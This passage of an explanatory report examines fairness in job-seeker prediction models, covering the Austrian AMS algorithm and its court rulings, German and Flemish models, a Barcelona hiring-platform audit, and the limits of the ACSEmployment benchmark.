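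Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test the model on real records. They used data on 678 job seekers under 25 who registered in Vienna in 2014, and held back about 200 of them for the test. The young-adult version was right for 67%. About two-thirds of the group did not find work by the short-term definition, so always predicting "no" would have been about as accurate. Half of the people the model placed in the high tier did not find work, compared with 27% in the agency's documentation.

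In the test set, women were nine percentage points more likely than men to find work, but the model was 19 points more likely to place them in the high tier. The reported ratio implies that it placed about 21% of women and 2% of men there. Its false-positive rate was also 19 points higher for women, so women who would not find work were more likely to miss out on support than men in the same position. Using separate cutoffs for women and men reduced the difference in selection rates to two points but lowered accuracy to 64%. The high tier contained only about 20 people in this test, so the size of these gaps is very uncertain.

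In this test, one version of the model scored too many women high, whereas the critics had feared it would score women too low. Either error can deprive women of support, because the agency planned to concentrate its help on people with middle scores.

#### The court rulings

The legal dispute was about data protection. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system because it saw no legal basis for profiling job seekers. It also objected that advisers might sometimes rely on the score alone, according to a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision and called for a new review.

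On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the agency and found no breach of EU data protection law, Eurofound (2025) reports. The court found that advisers always interviewed job seekers before assessing their chances and could correct the score, according to PPC Land. By then, the agency had already had to delete all the data, and the project is over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

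### German models with and without sex and nationality

Kern and colleagues (2024) compared models with and without protected attributes on German job-seeker records. The data cover 303,724 people and 643,690 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2016. The models predict whether a period will last more than a year, as 15.2% did. A positive prediction therefore means long-term unemployment, whereas on ACSEmployment it means employment.

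The 157 inputs mostly describe a person's past jobs, wages, benefits and unemployment. The researchers trained four types of model, each with and without sex and German nationality as inputs, and tested them on all periods that began in a later year. The table shows the results for 2016. Recall here is the share of long-term cases that fall within the 10% of periods with the highest predicted risk.

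| Model | AUC without | AUC with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.700 | 0.703 | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Penalized logistic regression | 0.760 | 0.760 | 27.4% | 27.3% |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.764 | 28.6% | 28.4% |
| Boosted trees | 0.770 | 0.771 | 29.1% | 29.3% |

Removing both attributes barely changed accuracy, perhaps because the detailed work histories contain much of the same information. The study reports gaps between groups for the models with and without the attributes combined, so it doesn't show whether removing the attributes narrowed the gaps.

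The 2021 version of the study reports gaps only for blind models. The next table shows the boosted trees' results for 2016 under three rules for choosing whom to support. Each figure is a difference in percentage points, either the share of women chosen minus the share of men, or the share of non-Germans chosen minus the share of Germans.

| Whom the agency supports | Women minus men | Non-Germans minus Germans |
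|---|---|---|
| Those who did stay unemployed for over a year | +1 | −2 |
| The 10% at highest risk | +3 | −6 |
| The 25% at highest risk | +7 | −12 |
| The middle 50% | −3 | +23 |

The blind model exaggerated the real differences under every rule and reversed their direction when the agency supported the middle group. With the same scores, non-Germans would be 12 points behind Germans in one program and 23 points ahead in another, because non-Germans more often had medium scores. Schooling explains only a little of the 23-point gap, which was still 19 points among people with a high-school diploma.

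In the 2024 study, the high-risk rules also missed a larger share of the non-Germans who stayed unemployed than of the Germans who did. German advisers still assess job seekers themselves, so these are gaps that such rules could produce if they were adopted.

The Flemish employment agency in Belgium uses a model to assess job seekers' chances of finding work. Of 213,429 registered job seekers assessed, only 18% were given a better than even chance of finding work within six months, according to Belga's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance*. *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers* (Desiere and Struyven, 2020) found that, among people who went on to find a job, the model was 2.6 times as likely to have wrongly classified those of foreign origin as high-risk as it was for others, at the cutoff that gave the highest accuracy.

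The Flemish model excludes sensitive characteristics, but language skills and other inputs carry much of the same information, as Kern and colleagues explain. The model was both more accurate and more unequal than a simple set of rules. The inequality was greatest when the agency flagged only the people with the worst prospects.

### Which error does harm

Whether an error hurts someone depends on how the prediction is used. An applicant can miss out on an interview because their score is too low, or a job seeker on extra help because their score is too high.

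| Use of the score | What a low predicted chance of work brings | Error that harms the person |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Rejection | Score too low |
| Flemish ranking for first contact | An earlier call from the agency | Score too high |
| Austrian cutoff at 66% | More support | Score too high |
| Austrian cutoff at 25% | No support from the agency itself | Score too low |

In the example of 200 invented people at the start, the same predictions could leave either group worse off, depending on how they were used. If a positive prediction led to an interview, group B would be worse off, because the model missed more of its employed members. If a positive prediction meant no help finding work, group A would be worse off, because the model wrongly predicted employment for 20% of its members without jobs, compared with 10% in group B.

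The 15-point equalized-odds gap for those people reflects only the difference in true-positive rates. The 10-point difference in false-positive rates matters more for a support program, and it favors the other group. An auditor who reports only the larger difference can therefore mislead readers about which group is at a disadvantage.

The agency and the job seeker may also disagree about which error is worse. Achterhold and colleagues point out that supporting someone who would have found work anyway costs the agency money, while refusing support harms someone who needed it. With a high cutoff for the top tier, fewer people lose support by mistake. But at the 66% cutoff, the agency would have supported 85% of the people in the Viennese records who did find work.

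Unneeded support can do harm. Kern and colleagues warn that some programs lead people into a cycle of insecure jobs, and that compulsory attendance can be a burden. Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* includes slides that distinguish between supporting job seekers and monitoring them. Someone of foreign origin whom the Flemish model wrongly classifies as high-risk might welcome an early call with an offer of training, but probably wouldn't welcome extra checks on whether they are looking hard enough for work.

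### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Employment services also refer candidates to employers, which is closer to hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy.

An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and one staff member turns it into search terms for TalentClue, a commercial platform. The platform returns a list of matching profiles, the staff member picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews people and decides whom to hire.

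Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. If all the other candidates were men, the impact ratio is about 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold. Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job were less equal.

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 0.99 |
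| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 0.97 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

The mid-salary ratio is just below 0.8, but there are enough records that the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The platform also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries, €16,492 on average compared with €17,639 for men. The average minimum was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so the gap is not only due to women and men seeking work in different sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

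The agency shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, compared with 5.8% of those from other EU countries and 6.5% of those from outside the EU. It shortlisted about ten of the 285 candidates recorded as non-binary or other (3.5%). Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed their records.

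These gaps do not show that the platform's software discriminated, because Galdón-Clavell had no access to its matching rules and no data on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did so. Withholding candidates' sex from a matching model would do little to protect women if staff could still filter them out.

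The full-time gap could reflect candidates' preferences, because staff may be following preferences that candidates gave when they registered. Galdón-Clavell argues that it cannot, because staff decide which vacancies to match candidates with, but that goes too far. According to the audit's own limitations section, applicants' characteristics may account for some of the differences.

The final result, which showed no significant difference by sex in who got a job, is also uncertain. The agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions, so its hiring records are probably incomplete, and 24% of all records lack the candidate's sex. There may have been too few recorded hires to detect a difference.

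An audit's result also depends on the year it covers. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. The agency may have become fairer, or more competition for each place may have changed who was shortlisted.

### What the benchmark leaves out

ACSEmployment does not record who applied for a job, so very different hiring processes can produce the same data. Suppose a town has 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women apply to a warehouse. It hires 10 men and 4 women, which is 20% of each group's applicants. If 50 women had applied and the warehouse had still hired only 4, its hiring rate for women would have been 8% and the impact ratio 0.4. A survey taken afterward would find 10 men and 4 women at work in both cases.

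The benchmark also gives a person's level of schooling but not their skills, licenses, past jobs or years of experience, so an auditor cannot compare equally qualified people. Most of the German models' inputs describe work history, which the benchmark lacks almost entirely. It also has no data on vacancies, interviews, offers or reasons for rejection. The Barcelona records include vacancies and shortlists, but even these were not enough to locate the cause of a gap.

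Past answers cannot show what happens once an agency acts on a prediction. Achterhold and colleagues point out that the Austrian scores assume advisers will keep giving the same support. Suppose that 70 of 100 people with the same inputs find work when they get training, but only 45 would without it. If all of them were trained in the past, a model perfectly calibrated on those records gives them a 70% chance. The agency then puts them in the high tier and withdraws the training, which makes the prediction wrong because only 45 now find work.

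*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) simulates such effects. In the simulation, women are more likely than men to stay unemployed only because they more often have care duties. The agency's model uses sex, care duties and schooling as inputs. Under an Austrian-style policy, which supports only people in the middle of the risk range, the gap between women and men rose to 17 percentage points. This is probably because the policy excludes the people at highest risk, many of whom are women with care duties. A later simulation, in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024), did not support the claim that the Austrian approach is more efficient.

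The results of such simulations depend on how much a program is assumed to help each group. To measure the actual effect, an agency would have to compare similar people with and without support. Achterhold and colleagues consider it unethical to withhold help just to collect data. But an agency with more eligible people than places has to turn some away anyway. If it chose among them by lottery, it could learn how the program affects women and men without leaving any places empty.
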